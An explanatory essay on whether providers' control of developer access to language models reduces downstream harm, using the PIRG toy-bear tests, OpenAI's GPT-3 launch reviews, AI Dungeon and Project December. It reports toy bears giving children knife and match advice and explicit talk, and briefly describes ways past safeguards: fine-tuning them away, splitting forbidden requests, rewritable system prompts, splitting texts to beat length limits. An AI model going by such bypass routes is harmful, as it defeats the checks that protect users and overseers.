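# Gating developer access to frontier language models: does it prevent harm downstream?

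## What does it mean to gate developer access to a language model?

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and writes text in reply. A handful of companies make the most capable ones, including OpenAI, whose GPT models run ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. These companies offer their own chatbots and also sell access to the same models to other businesses, which build them into tutoring apps, coding tools, customer-service desks and toys. The company that runs a model and sells access to it is the *model provider*. Whoever builds a product on the model is a *downstream developer*, and the person who uses that product is the *end user*. The developer's software sends text to the provider's servers through an application programming interface (API) and gets an answer back. The model runs on those servers, so the developer never holds a copy of it.

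*Gating* means deciding which developers may use a model, on what conditions, and when they lose access. The provider can turn a developer away, forbid certain products, check the traffic, and cut off a developer that breaks the rules. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) compared the wider idea to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building. Customers can use the model but don't get the information they would need to copy or alter it. His early example was OpenAI's GPT-3, which only approved customers could use. He notes that OpenAI restricted access partly for commercial reasons and partly because of the worry that people would use an unrestricted model to mass-produce disinformation.

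### From the child to the model and back

A talking teddy bear has a microphone, a speaker and an internet connection, but no chip that could run a language model. The forum post *AI Teddy Bears* describes a purchased bear that was in effect a smart-home device, which the owner connects to Wi-Fi through a phone app.

Suppose a four-year-old asks the bear where the knives are. In a typical design, the bear sends the recording to the toy maker's servers, where software turns speech into text. The toy maker's program then places the question after the *system prompt*, a set of standing instructions that the toy maker wrote and the child never sees. These might tell the model to be a cheerful bear, use short words and avoid frightening subjects. The program usually adds the last few exchanges so that the bear can stay on topic, then sends everything to the provider over the API. The provider's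 computers check that the toy maker's account is in good standing, perhaps run the text through a classifier (a program that sorts requests by risk), and feed it to the model. The answer returns the same way, the toy maker may filter it, and a synthetic voice reads it out.

Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) tested toys for the US consumer group PIRG in *Trouble in Toyland 2025*. They asked Kumma, a bear from the Singapore company FoloToy that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, where to find knives. Kumma suggested a kitchen drawer or a knife block, and advised asking an adult for help. A rival toy, Curio's Grok, refused most questions of this sort.

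When a toy maker builds a toy bear on a provider's language model, the provider has the text of the conversation. By default, OpenAI keeps logs that may include prompts and responses for up to 30 days to enforce its rules, according to OpenAI's *Your data*. Some approved customers can keep their content out of those logs, and they then take on responsibility for their users' compliance. But the provider can't see the bear's box, the age range on it, the shop that sells it, or any filter the toy maker applies after the answer has left the provider's servers. It may infer from the system prompt that the speaker is a small child, if the toy maker mentioned it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that the company's models rarely have information about what happens downstream or what safeguards exist outside the model.

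The toy maker controls nearly everything that makes the product a toy. It picks the model, writes the instructions and chooses the audience. It also decides whether to follow OpenAI's *Safety best practices*, whose recommendations include attacking the product in testing, making users log in, limiting what they can type and giving them a way to report problems. But it cannot look inside the model. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) points out that a developer cannot probe somebody else's model as it could one built in-house, and so struggles to explain the model's answers. *Position is Power* (2025) adds that any company along the chain can insert its own system prompt, often without the knowledge of the companies and users further down.

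Parents know the least about which model a toy uses. Murray and colleagues could not identify the model in two of the three toys they managed to test fully. For one of those two, their best clue was a fine-print list of companies that might receive the child's data.

Cobbe and colleagues call the point beyond which a company can see little of the supply chain, because it deals only with its direct contractual partners, the *accountability horizon*. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) also uses the term. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) adds that a risk may come from the way two companies' technologies interact, rather than from either company's decision alone. For example, "Try the kitchen drawer" is a good answer to a question about where to find knives in a cooking app, but it was a bad one coming from a teddy bear.

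### Four points of control

A provider can intervene at four points, and they differ a good deal in what they could do about the bear.

The first stage is *admission*, when the provider decides who may open an account. It can ask for a name, a payment card, company documents or proof of identity, and it can refuse customers in countries it does not serve. These checks could stop a toy maker that lies about who it is or that the provider has already banned, but they would not stop a respectable company from selling a badly made toy bear, because the provider does not check the product at this stage.

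*Approval of the use* means that the provider considers the proposed product and permits it, forbids it or attaches conditions. Shevlane describes how OpenAI sorted uses of GPT-3. Extracting keywords from a passage was generally allowed, spam was forbidden, and writing social media posts was decided case by case. A provider can review a written description or examine the finished product, as an app store does. A reviewer who asked for Kumma's system prompt and spent an afternoon talking to the toy might have kept it from reaching children at all. A five-minute trial might well have missed the problem, because all three toys that Murray and colleagues tested tended to avoid questions about sex and drugs early in a conversation. At other times, one of them would discuss explicit sexual topics at length. Approval can also become outdated, because the toy maker can rewrite the system prompt after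 the review.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which took effect on 20 November 2026, do not require such approval for ordinary apps, but they do for national-security and law-enforcement uses and for *intermediaries*, the services that pass direct access to OpenAI's models on to third parties. An intermediary puts another party between the provider and the developer, so the provider may know the intermediary well but barely know the toy maker.

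*Conditions during use* are the rules that bind a developer once it has access, and the checks that enforce them. Most of the rules are in a usage policy, which is part of the contract. OpenAI forbids developers from exposing minors to graphic sexual or violent content. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers both the developer and its end users, and has extra guidelines for products that serve minors. OpenAI has said ChatGPT is not meant for children under 13, yet toy makers were using OpenAI's models in products for children as young as three. When Murray and colleagues asked about this, OpenAI pointed them to its usage policies and said it monitors for violations.

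Monitoring could plausibly have caught the bear's sexual conversations, especially if the system prompt mentioned children. It is much less likely to have caught the conversations about knives, which would not stand out in a log. Much also depends on whether the provider can tell users apart. If a developer attaches a code to each end user's requests, the provider can block a single person. OpenAI calls this code a safety identifier and recommends it for products with individual users, but does not require it.

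*Revocation* suspends or ends the developer's access. OpenAI's *Safety checks* says that, for GPT-5 and later models, a classifier assigns requests to risk levels, and repeated high-risk requests bring an error and a warning email. If they continue, usually for seven days, OpenAI stops the organisation's access to the model. (The scheme's blocks on individual users currently concern suspicious biology and chemistry, so rude remarks from a toy bear would not trigger them.) Revocation can work faster than a toy recall. A recall of lead-painted blocks depends on parents reading the notice and sending the blocks back, whereas a provider can instantly cut the model off from every bear already sold. But somebody has to notice the problem first. OpenAI suspended FoloToy in November 2025 only after PIRG had published its findings, as NPR's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups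 warn against AI* (2025) recounts. A bear that has lost one model can also use another. Kumma already let its owner choose among several, and it gave its most detailed instructions for lighting a match while running on a model from the French company Mistral.

### Gating and the safeguards inside the model

Providers can also prevent harm by changing what the model will do. They train it to refuse certain requests and add filters that block certain outputs. Shevlane calls these *software-level* controls and distinguishes them from *procedural* controls, which govern who may use the system and for what. Gating is a procedural control. For example, a provider that does not want its model to diagnose illnesses could remove medical text from the training data, or it could leave the model unchanged and turn away customers who want a diagnosis tool.

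Refusals and filters normally apply to every customer. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, divides its instructions into hard rules, which developers and users cannot override, and defaults, which they can. Under the hard rules, a model should refuse to help build a bomb whatever the system prompt contains, but developers can change its tone, style and much else.

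Evidence on gating needs to separate the effect of a provider's customer checks from the effect of the model's safeguards. If a model refuses to help a criminal, the safeguard prevented the harm, not the checks. But safeguards don't make the checks redundant. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) covers tests in which sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half the time when allowed ten attempts. Safeguards also miss some harms because the model has no reason to refuse. For example, OpenAI's Spec has additional principles for users under 18, but they can help only when the model has some indication that the user is a child.

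The two approaches sometimes overlap. Anthropic lets customers apply for looser safeguards in cybersecurity and the life sciences, subject to verification, so a decision about the customer determines how strict the model's filters are. Anthropic also notes that triggering a filter does not by itself mean a customer has broken the rules.

### Careless developers, malicious developers and misbehaving users

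The harms that gating is supposed to prevent have different authors, and what works on one may do nothing about another.

A careless developer means well but writes a minimal system prompt and releases the product without testing it. The toys in the PIRG tests seem to fit this description, since their makers had included guardrails, but these varied in quality and sometimes failed entirely. Finding such a problem is harder for the provider than getting it fixed, because the developer has a business to protect and little reason to keep the fault, so a threat to withdraw access would probably be enough.

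A malicious developer intends harm, or wants money and does not mind causing harm. For example, a developer might build a toy bear to coax names, addresses and voice recordings out of children. Murray and colleagues point out that scammers already use recordings to clone children's voices. The bear's maker would describe it as an educational toy when applying for access, and would reapply under another name if banned. Anthropic's policy prohibits using a different account to evade a ban, which suggests that people try. Admission checks matter most for this kind of developer, but their effectiveness depends on how well the provider can detect lies.

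An honest developer's users may also misuse the product. OpenAI warns developers that some users will probably try this sooner or later, especially in apps with a wide range of uses. The app in *AI Teddy Bears* gave the owner a field for rewriting the bear's system prompt. The author's own bear ignored the field, but a bear that obeyed it would be a general-purpose chatbot that its owner could use for anything. Vetting the toy maker would turn up nothing, because the toy maker is honest. Monitoring can help if it identifies the individual user. Otherwise, the provider has to choose between tolerating the misuse and cutting off every owner's bear.

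One can learn little from a count of banned accounts, then, without knowing which of these people were behind them.

### Why nobody can gate an open-weight model after release

All four points of control depend on the model staying on the provider's servers. Some companies instead publish their models' *weights*, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with suitable hardware can download such an *open-weight* model and run it privately. The maker then has no account to refuse and no traffic to monitor. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states plainly that the maker also cannot take the model back. Shevlane explains that people cannot revoke information once they have shared it, and that recipients can pass it on.

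Releasing a model with partial restrictions has not worked well. Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT would produce offensive output, so they published the model without the last piece of code it needed to generate text. Shevlane thinks this was no solution, since users who found substitute code online could use the model fully and the rest could not use it at all. Safeguards trained into a model's weights are also fragile, because anyone who has the weights can train them further. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) counts thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable their safeguards. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore warns against relying on prevention alone once weights are public. A company that hosts an open-weight model for others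 can still gate its own service, but a developer it refuses can download the same weights and run them elsewhere.

How much this undermines gating depends partly on how good the open models are. The 2025 safety report put them less than a year behind the best closed models, and its 2026 successor found that major releases had narrowed the gap since January 2025. That is close enough for many products. Kumma, for example, was using GPT-4o in late 2025, when the model was about a year and a half old.

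So when a provider refuses a toy maker, the fair comparison is usually between the bear built on that provider's model and the bear built on whatever model the maker can get instead, which may have better safeguards, worse ones or none. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) notes that an application built around one model's quirks can be expensive to move to another, so a refusal may have an effect even when alternatives exist. The question is whether control over developers reduces harm to the people downstream, by how much, and whether the reduction outweighs the drawbacks, which include useful products that never appear, private conversations that a provider stores and inspects, and the power a few companies gain over who may build what.

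## Why might controlling who builds on a model prevent harm?

Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should hold people liable for misconduct that they might have prevented, even though they were not its main authors or beneficiaries. His examples include accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud. A model provider is in much the same position when a developer uses its model to build a harmful talking toy bear, because the provider did not build the toy but could have refused to supply the model.

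Controlling access through model providers is attractive in practice because there are few providers and many developers. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) argues that companies that modify other people's models are so numerous and varied that regulating them directly may be impractical and could stifle innovation. It concludes that rules for the companies upstream will be necessary. But convenience alone is a poor reason to regulate providers. According to *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (2017), making a gatekeeper liable for corporate wrongdoing makes sense only if adding that liability to the wrongdoers' own penalties deters wrongdoing more cost-effectively than the alternatives.

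The case for gating rests on four premises: a harmful product needs a model that few companies can supply, the provider can see enough to notice trouble, it can step in before most of the harm has happened, and developers behave better because they fear losing access.

### A scarce input that the provider can watch

In *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023) studied how propagandists might use language models for covert campaigns to sway opinion. The researchers came from OpenAI and research centres at Stanford and Georgetown. They concluded that such a campaign needs someone to build a capable model, the propagandist to get access to it, the text to reach people, and those people to believe it. Defenders have a chance to intervene at each of these steps.

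For the access stage, they list several restrictions that a provider could impose. It could ask customers to declare a purpose and cut off those who stray from it, serve only known companies and research organisations, cap the number of outputs, or screen what customers type. It could also forbid developers from building apps that let other people enter arbitrary text, because a propagandist can use an honest developer's chatbot as well as his own account. That last rule would be drastic today, because most chatbots are apps of this kind, as is a talking bear.

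The same authors acknowledge that companies that want to sell access have strong reasons to skip slow reviews, and that a propagandist can move to whichever provider asks the fewest questions. They call this a collective action problem. They also say that the restrictions will do less if public models are good enough for the propagandist's purposes. Such models have probably become less scarce since they wrote in January 2023.

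Shevlane makes the best case for the second premise, that the provider can see how developers use its model. A developer might promise to build a chatbot that answers only mathematics questions. The developer's software inserts each question into a template of sample exchanges, including one in which the chatbot declines to name a presidential candidate. All of this passes through the provider's servers, so if the template later disappeared, the provider could notice that the mathematics chatbot had become a general one. It could likewise compare a toy maker's description of its bear with the bear's system prompt. The makers of open-weight models cannot make such comparisons, and *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) describes the usage policies for these models as often missing or non-binding.

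### Acting before most of the harm has happened

Testing before release will miss some dangers. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) gives several reasons: testers cannot try every use, some problems arise only when a model interacts with other systems, and users invent techniques that make an existing model more capable. The paper focuses on catastrophic risk, which it illustrates with made-up scenarios. In one, a company raises the number of prompts that customers may send per hour. Automated agents that used to stall after a few minutes now work well, and journalists discover that somebody is using them to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for everyone except approved customers in critical services. Stricter checks on applicants might not have helped, because the danger appeared only after the limit changed.

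O'Brien and colleagues sort the possible responses into five groups. A provider can restrict particular users, limit how much they use the model, remove features, prohibit certain applications, or shut the model down. This range gives the provider options between ignoring a problem and breaking every customer's product. Some failures also unfold too quickly for a committee to respond. Faulty trading software cost Knight Capital $440 million in under an hour in 2012, and they therefore want some restrictions to trigger automatically.

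A provider that can act quickly may still choose not to. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, when few products depended on either. The authors worry that companies will become less willing to withdraw models as more customers build on them. After an interruption, customers may leave for a less cautious competitor. False alarms can also cut off harmless products or teach staff to ignore alerts. The authors' remedies include contracts that permit sudden restrictions, and backup systems for customers whose failure could endanger people.

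### How much harm could a provider prevent?

Four numbers are enough for a rough estimate:

**Share of harm prevented = c × d × p × t**

- *c* is the share of harmful products that depend on this provider.
- *d* is the share of those products that the provider detects.
- *p* is the share of the detected products whose developers do not return under another name or switch to another model.
- *t* is the share of the harm that is still to come when the provider detects the product.

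To use invented numbers, suppose that 60% of harmful products depend on the provider and it detects half of those. Suppose also that 40% of the developers it cuts off neither return nor switch to another model, and that three quarters of the harm is still to come when they are cut off. The provider would then prevent 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.09, or 9%, of the harm, despite catching half of the harmful products on its platform.

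Perfect detection would raise the share of harm prevented to only 18%, and so would doubling *p*. If nine in ten developers came back or switched, even perfect detection would prevent only 4.5% of the harm. Gating works very well only if all four numbers are high, and even at 0.9 each it prevents only 66% of the harm.

The formula gives more sensible answers when applied separately to careless and malicious developers. A careless toy maker may well fix its bear after a warning, which should count as a success in *p* even though the company keeps its access. With *p* at 0.9 and the other numbers as before, the provider prevents 20% of the harm from careless developers. Malicious developers hide better and try again. If the provider detects a fifth of them and a tenth of those give up, it prevents 0.9% of the harm they cause.

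The formula leaves out the benefits lost when the provider refuses honest products by mistake. It also assumes that a developer who switches models does as much harm as before, although the new model could be better or worse at refusing dangerous requests. The shares should reflect the amount of harm rather than the number of products, since one product that helps somebody build a weapon matters more than a thousand products that are rude to their users.

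The largest omission is deterrence. Some developers may never build the harmful product, or may build it more carefully, because they expect to lose access otherwise. If the threat alone prevented a fifth of the harm, and the provider then prevented 9% of the remainder, the total would be about 27%, three times the 9% without deterrence. The true gain would probably be smaller, because the developers who are easiest to deter are likely to be the ones the provider would have caught anyway. Deterrence is also hard to measure, because a provider that bans very few developers may have deterred the rest or may not be looking for violations.

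### What makes the threat of a ban credible?

*The New Gatekeepers* describes a technique common well beyond AI, in which a firm reserves the right in its contracts to inspect the companies it deals with, then pressures or punishes those that break the rules. Whether the threat works depends on how likely violations are to be detected and how severe the penalty is.

Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, estimated how much money propagandists could save by using a language model. Wages and workloads in press reports on Russian operations implied an average cost of about 44 cents per human-written post. He assumed that workers could review a model's drafts two to ten times as fast as they could write their own. If three quarters of the drafts were usable, a campaign of ten million posts would save roughly $3 million.

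A ban does not stop the propagandist in this model. It costs a worker between half an hour and two hours to open a new account, or about $7 on average. Even so, enough small penalties add up. If the only alternative is writing by hand, a provider that detects about 4% of the outputs makes its model not worth using. (The 95% interval runs from 0.9% to 12%.)

The result changes a great deal if the propagandist can use an open model that is 90% as good. He then switches to it once the provider detects about 0.2% of outputs, and monitoring adds less than $250,000 in total to the cost of the campaign. A similar comparison later in the paper gives $740,000, with an interval from $44,000 to $3 million, so the exact figure deserves little weight. But it seems right that a provider cannot impose a cost greater than what the customer would lose by switching to the next-best option.

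Real propagandists may be less willing to make an effort than Musser's cost model assumes, so small inconveniences may deter more of them than it predicts. Musser notes that networks of Twitter accounts had posted ChatGPT's stock refusal messages, which suggests that their operators were using a monitored service even though he calculated that an open model would often be the better choice.

An ordinary business has much more to lose than $7. Suppose a toy maker would lose $1 million if its provider cut it off, and it thinks there is a 1% chance of this happening because of a fault that testing would find. It should be willing to spend up to $10,000 on the testing. Musser points out that developers also have a reason to police their users, because a provider could revoke a developer's access when its app's users abuse the model. These incentives depend on the developer believing that it could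 lose access, however. FoloToy lost its access only after a consumer group detected the problem.

Publicizing enforcement helps, but giving too much detail about it does not. Anderljung and Hazell's *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (2023) compares detection methods to speed cameras, which work less well when drivers know where they are. Withholding such details makes sense for catching malicious developers, but careless ones still need to know what the rules require.

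### The trouble with screening mostly honest applicants

A provider can try to refuse access to developers who would build harmful products, before those products have done any harm. This is difficult because most applicants are honest.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 500 of 100,000 applicants would build something harmful. The provider's check catches 80% of those 500 and wrongly refuses 2% of the other applicants. It stops 400 harmful developers and admits 100, but it also refuses 1,990 of the 99,500 honest developers. Only about 17% of its 2,390 refusals are right.

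A second review of each refused application would help. At an hour each, the reviews would take one person about 60 working weeks, which is manageable for a large company. If the reviewer cleared nine in ten of the honest developers and mistakenly cleared one in ten of the harmful ones, the provider would then refuse 199 honest developers and 360 harmful ones, so 64% of the refusals would be right.

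Whether 17% is acceptable depends on what the mistakes cost. Anderljung and Hazell propose weighing this with a *Misuse-Use Tradeoff*, the product of two ratios:

**Value ratio** = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average benefit of a use)

**Targetedness ratio** = (share of misuses caught ÷ share of uses wrongly caught) × (average effect on misuses ÷ average effect on uses)

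If the product is above 1, the harm the restriction prevents outweighs the benefit it destroys. The example has one harmful developer for every 199 honest ones, and the check is 40 times as likely to catch a harmful developer as an honest one. If a refusal ends both kinds of project completely, the check is worthwhile when a harmful developer does more than about five times as much harm as an honest one does good. A toy that harvests children's voices for scammers surely does that much harm, though a misleading horoscope app may not.

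Checks quickly become hard to justify as they get less accurate. Anderljung and Hazell mention an early OpenAI tool for recognising AI-written text, which caught 26% of it and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written text. A customer check with those error rates would be justified only if each harmful developer did about 69 times as much harm as an honest one does good. It would be even harder to justify if honest developers give up after a refusal while malicious ones go elsewhere, which seems quite likely.

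### When the harm is rare but catastrophic

Now suppose that only one applicant in 100,000 is dangerous, but this one would help make a biological weapon. The same check has an 80% chance of stopping the dangerous applicant and refuses about 2,000 honest ones, so roughly one refusal in 2,500 is correct.

That may be worthwhile, even though it looks absurd. If the catastrophe would do a million times as much harm as an average honest developer does good, the expected benefit of the check equals the work of 800,000 honest developers, while the work of only 2,000 is lost. Even if nine in ten attackers found another model after being refused, the benefit would still be 40 times the loss.

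This reasoning is easy to abuse, because a large enough imagined disaster can justify almost any restriction. The answer also depends heavily on the probability that an applicant is dangerous, which nobody knows. If only one applicant in 100 million is dangerous, the expected benefit falls to the value of 800 honest developers' work, and the check does more harm than good. A check that misses one attacker in five also cannot be the only defence, whatever that probability is.

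Anderljung and Hazell think that limiting access is more likely to be warranted if later defences are inadequate, the potential harm is large, and the restriction mostly spares legitimate users. Their example is drug-discovery software. Two researchers reversed its scoring to reward toxicity, and within hours it had proposed over 40,000 toxic molecules. Once somebody has released a nerve agent, little can be done except treat the victims, so it makes sense to intervene early. (The researchers had built the software from public data and code, so controlling access to one version would not have stopped a determined chemist.) Toy bears are easier to deal with after release, because a parent can switch one off and a shop can stop selling it. This weakens the case for screening every toy maker in advance, though not the case for being able to cut off a toy maker's access.

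A provider can also reduce the burden on honest developers by checking only those who want the most dangerous capabilities. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes keeping less capable systems broadly accessible and providing the most capable ones according to legitimate need, with every use traceable to an accountable party. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) adds that selective access can do some good directly, for example when developers of cyber defence tools get new models first.

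### Does it matter who the customer is?

One objection to controlling who builds on a model is that harm depends on what people do with it, not on who they are. Anderljung and Hazell concede much of this. A question about how to hack a network may come from a criminal or from the network's security staff, and the model's maker often lacks the context to tell which. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026) argues that the provider may be the best judge of a model's dangers in general but a bad judge of whether a particular action is acceptable in a particular company.

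*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) argues for checking who the user is, because the same question can serve legitimate research or harm. Its example is a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher might ask it, and so might somebody who wants to build a virus that evades immunity. If the difference lies in who is asking and why, a filter that checks only the text can't reliably tell the two apart. Anyone can claim to work in a laboratory, but a verified identity or a biosafety certificate is harder to fake.

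Wybitul also points out that attackers can break a forbidden request into innocent-looking questions, which a filter will let through one by one. If sensitive questions require a credential, clever wording is no longer enough to get answers. If the provider asks for credentials only where it would otherwise refuse, legitimate users who ignore the offer are no worse off. Wybitul puts the cost of an identity check at under $2 per user. His scheme is an untested proposal, and he admits that it would link people's names to sensitive questions and could exclude researchers in countries that do not issue the right certificates.

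This answer works well for a virologist with her own account but less well for downstream developers, because the provider verifies the company, not the users who ask the questions. A tutoring company with valid documents may have a million unverified users. O'Brien and colleagues note that these indirect users are harder to identify, and that reaching them may require customer checks and data-sharing.

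## What happened when OpenAI approved each application in advance?

When OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 in June 2020, developers needed the company's permission before they could release a product built on it. OpenAI kept this rule for a little over two years, then dropped it in stages, finishing in November 2022, three weeks before it released ChatGPT.

### Why OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 instead of publishing it

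OpenAI had published GPT-3's predecessor, GPT-2, despite worrying that people would use it for disinformation. For GPT-3, OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for offering an API instead. Sales would help pay for its research, safety and policy work. Few organisations other than big companies could run such large models themselves, so an API would make them available to smaller businesses. An API would also let OpenAI respond to misuse more easily than if it published the model. OpenAI could not predict what people would build, so it preferred to start with a few customers and widen access over time.

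Even a company with a perfectly harmless model of that size would have had good commercial reasons to keep it on its own servers.

At first, developers had to apply to join a private beta to experiment with the model, and then pass a *production review* before releasing anything. The reviewers considered whether OpenAI supported the proposed use, how open-ended and how risky the app was, how the developer planned to deal with misuse, and who the end users were.

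OpenAI gave a lot of weight to how open-ended an app was, because it thought an app was especially easy to misuse if anyone could type any prompt and get large amounts of text back. A developer could make its app safer by having a person check the output, restricting who could use it, filtering content, limiting the length of inputs and outputs, or keeping the model to one topic.

### Inside the review

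Developers applied on a Pre-Launch Review Request form, which OpenAI has since withdrawn. They described the app in no more than five lines, listed their safeguards, and stated how much a user could type and how much the model could write back. They also sent a short video of each feature, which had to include at least one irrelevant or inappropriate input. The maker of a talking toy bear would have had to film the bear responding to such an input, which might have alerted a careless company to a problem. But the company would have chosen the input, so a dishonest one could have picked something the bear handled well.

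Developers also requested a *token quota*, a limit on how many tokens (words and word fragments) the model would take in and produce for them. OpenAI typically replied within two business days with an approval, a request for more information or a refusal.

In the OpenAI developer forum thread *Successful Pre-launch Review Request examples?*, jkane asked to see requests that had succeeded. An OpenAI employee answered that the review was mainly for safety. She added that the company wanted to help people get approved and tried to explain its refusals so that developers could fix their products.

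OpenAI published guidelines that sorted uses by how likely it was to approve them, so developers could check their ideas in advance. In *Exploring GPT-3*, Tingiris (2021) worked through the process with a sample app that answered questions only from a file its developer had supplied. He expected the app to fall into the group that was almost always approved, but warned that OpenAI decided every case individually. He also noted that the approval process helped OpenAI plan how much computing power it would need.

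The guidelines became more detailed over time. The changelog for OpenAI's usage policies begins in February 2021, when the company clarified that it did not permit generators of tweets or Instagram posts. Two weeks later it added detailed requirements for the case-by-case uses. A developer who posted *Confused with the use case guideline* quoted a rule under which OpenAI "sometimes" approved apps that summarise text, if they accepted at most 150 tokens, about a paragraph, and used its content filter. For apps that continue a user's writing, output was limited to 30 tokens, a little over 20 words.

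Developers soon found gaps in these rules. The developer who had asked about summarisers wondered whether an app could split a 600-token text into four requests. In jkane's thread, somebody noticed that an app could get around the limit by storing a long text as a document and asking questions about it. *Content Completer requirements library* complained that Conversion.ai was generating about 100 tokens at a time, far above the published limit. OpenAI may have had a good reason to approve this, but other developers had no way to learn what it was.

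### AI Dungeon, a showcase that went wrong

*It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (Simonite, 2021) tells the story of AI Dungeon, a text adventure that the Utah startup Latitude launched in December 2019. Players type what their character does or says, and a language model writes what happens next. Few apps are as open-ended, but OpenAI gave Latitude early access to GPT-3 in the summer of 2020 and used the game in its marketing.

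Some players got the game to write sexual stories about children. OpenAI and Latitude give different accounts of how this was discovered. Simonite reports, in an article reproduced by the AI Incident Database, that OpenAI found the stories in April 2021 with a new monitoring system and asked Latitude to act immediately. Latitude says in AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters* that it learned in early 2021 that players were publishing such stories, that it then approached OpenAI, and that OpenAI responded by changing its content policy to prohibit them.

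Both accounts could be partly true, since Latitude could see the stories that players published while OpenAI could see the private ones too. Either way, OpenAI knew Latitude and its product well and still did not prevent the misuse, which surfaced after launch. It is hard to see how a two-minute video would have helped, since Latitude was honest and the misuse came from some of its users.

Latitude's remedy also went badly. The company began testing a filter on 26 April 2021, according to Utah Business. Players complained that it did not work and that the company was invading their privacy, and TechSpot quotes one who said the model itself was still producing the forbidden material. Neither Latitude nor OpenAI published counts of stories containing such material from before and after the filter, so outsiders cannot tell how much it helped.

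The players' worries about privacy turned out to be reasonable. On 27 May, Latitude learned that somebody had posted around 100 extracts from players' stories on the message board 4chan. The AI Dungeon guidebook traces them to a contractor who was labelling text for OpenAI's effort to detect sexual content involving children. OpenAI had shared the stories for this purpose without Latitude's knowledge or permission. Monitoring private conversations for abuse in this way requires somebody to read some of them, and that person can leak them.

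### Project December, the app that skipped the review

In the summer of 2020, Jason Rohrer, an independent game designer, used a borrowed beta-testing credential to build a chatbot website called Project December, which he opened to the public at the start of September. Users paid $5 to talk to ready-made characters, including a friendly companion named Samantha, or to create their own with a paragraph of description and one sample line of speech. One user, Joshua Barbeau, created a simulation of his fiancée, who had died eight years before. The Algorithmic Bridge's *When AI Can Revive the Dead* recounts that he talked to it for months and felt better about his loss.

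The San Francisco Chronicle told Barbeau's story in July 2021. Rohrer expected more visitors and asked OpenAI for a larger quota. OpenAI replied that his site broke its guidelines in numerous ways, though it acknowledged that users had found value in it and offered to help him bring it into line. It set three conditions:

- Users could no longer create their own characters.
- The site had to filter sensitive topics.
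- Rohrer had to monitor conversations for toxic language.

Rohrer refused. In an interview that CodeNewbie published that summer, he called the monitoring a gross violation of his users' privacy. OpenAI had told him it feared, for example, that a depressed user might ask a chatbot whether to kill himself and get the wrong answer. Rohrer thought adults should decide for themselves what to type. He also said the project had existed only by "flying under OpenAI's radar".

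On 1 September 2021, Rohrer posted OpenAI's notice that it was cutting off his access. The Algorithmic Bridge assumes that OpenAI had originally allowed the site to go live, but the borrowed credential and Rohrer's own words suggest it had not. OpenAI seems not to have enforced its mandatory review. Anyone with working credentials could connect a public website to GPT-3, and this one ran for about a year without approval.

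The quota seems to have been a more effective control than the review. A small unapproved app could go unnoticed, but its developer had to contact OpenAI to grow. This limits how much harm an app can do before anyone looks at it, at least when the harm depends on the number of users. It would not help much against a developer who needs only a few answers from the model, or one who collects several credentials.

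The chatbot, Samantha, kept running after it lost GPT-3 because Rohrer had already connected the site to GPT-2 and to GPT-J, an open-weight model from the research group EleutherAI. Futurism's *OpenAI Shuts Down GPT-3 Bot Used To Emulate Dead Fiancée* reports that it ran on these weaker, less convincing models until Rohrer decided to shut it down. On 11 September he claimed, in a post that Gadgets 360 reproduces, that OpenAI was searching all prompts for the name "Samantha" and closing any account that matched. If so, OpenAI was using its access to prompts to stop a banned product from coming back, though a search for a common first name would presumably have caught some unrelated apps.

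None of these accounts documents an injury to a user of Project December, and the best-known user found it helpful. OpenAI's fear about suicidal users was serious, but with the service gone, it is hard to check whether the shutdown prevented any harm. Ending the service could also hurt people. The sister of Barbeau's fiancée had asked whether someone who loses access to such a chatbot would have to grieve all over again.

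### What OpenAI had learned by March 2022

On 18 November 2021, OpenAI stopped making developers wait for access to its API, which tens of thousands were already using. OpenAI (2021) attributed the change to better safeguards, including a free content filter and models that followed instructions more reliably. Anyone in a supported country could now experiment with the API straight away, but still needed approval before launching an app. OpenAI banned adult content at the same time because its system could not reliably tell harmful uses from acceptable ones.

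Four months later, OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reported that in almost two years the company had "detected and stopped hundreds of actors" trying to misuse GPT-3. The company had prepared mainly for political disinformation and, with its code-writing model Codex, for malware. But much of the misuse was unforeseen or more common than it had expected, such as spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. OpenAI admitted that it had been slow to deal with some cases because it had no clear policy on them.

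Any review before launch can cover only the dangers that reviewers have thought of. The people who planned OpenAI's review were careful, but they focused on the wrong dangers. But the mistake would have been harder to discover if OpenAI had published the model and could not see how people were using it.

The limits on output length are the clearest example. OpenAI had imposed them because past propaganda campaigns had involved people writing long, misleading articles by hand. Honest developers designed products around the limits for a time, but when OpenAI ran a pilot with longer outputs, it found that the restrictions "had little effect on policy violations". It came to believe that short posts that draw attention to misleading content might be the bigger danger.

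OpenAI published no numbers from this pilot, and it tested long-form writing with only a small number of customers. If it picked careful ones, they might have behaved well under any limit. Still, this pilot is the closest thing in the period to a test of whether a particular condition worked, and the condition hardly worked.

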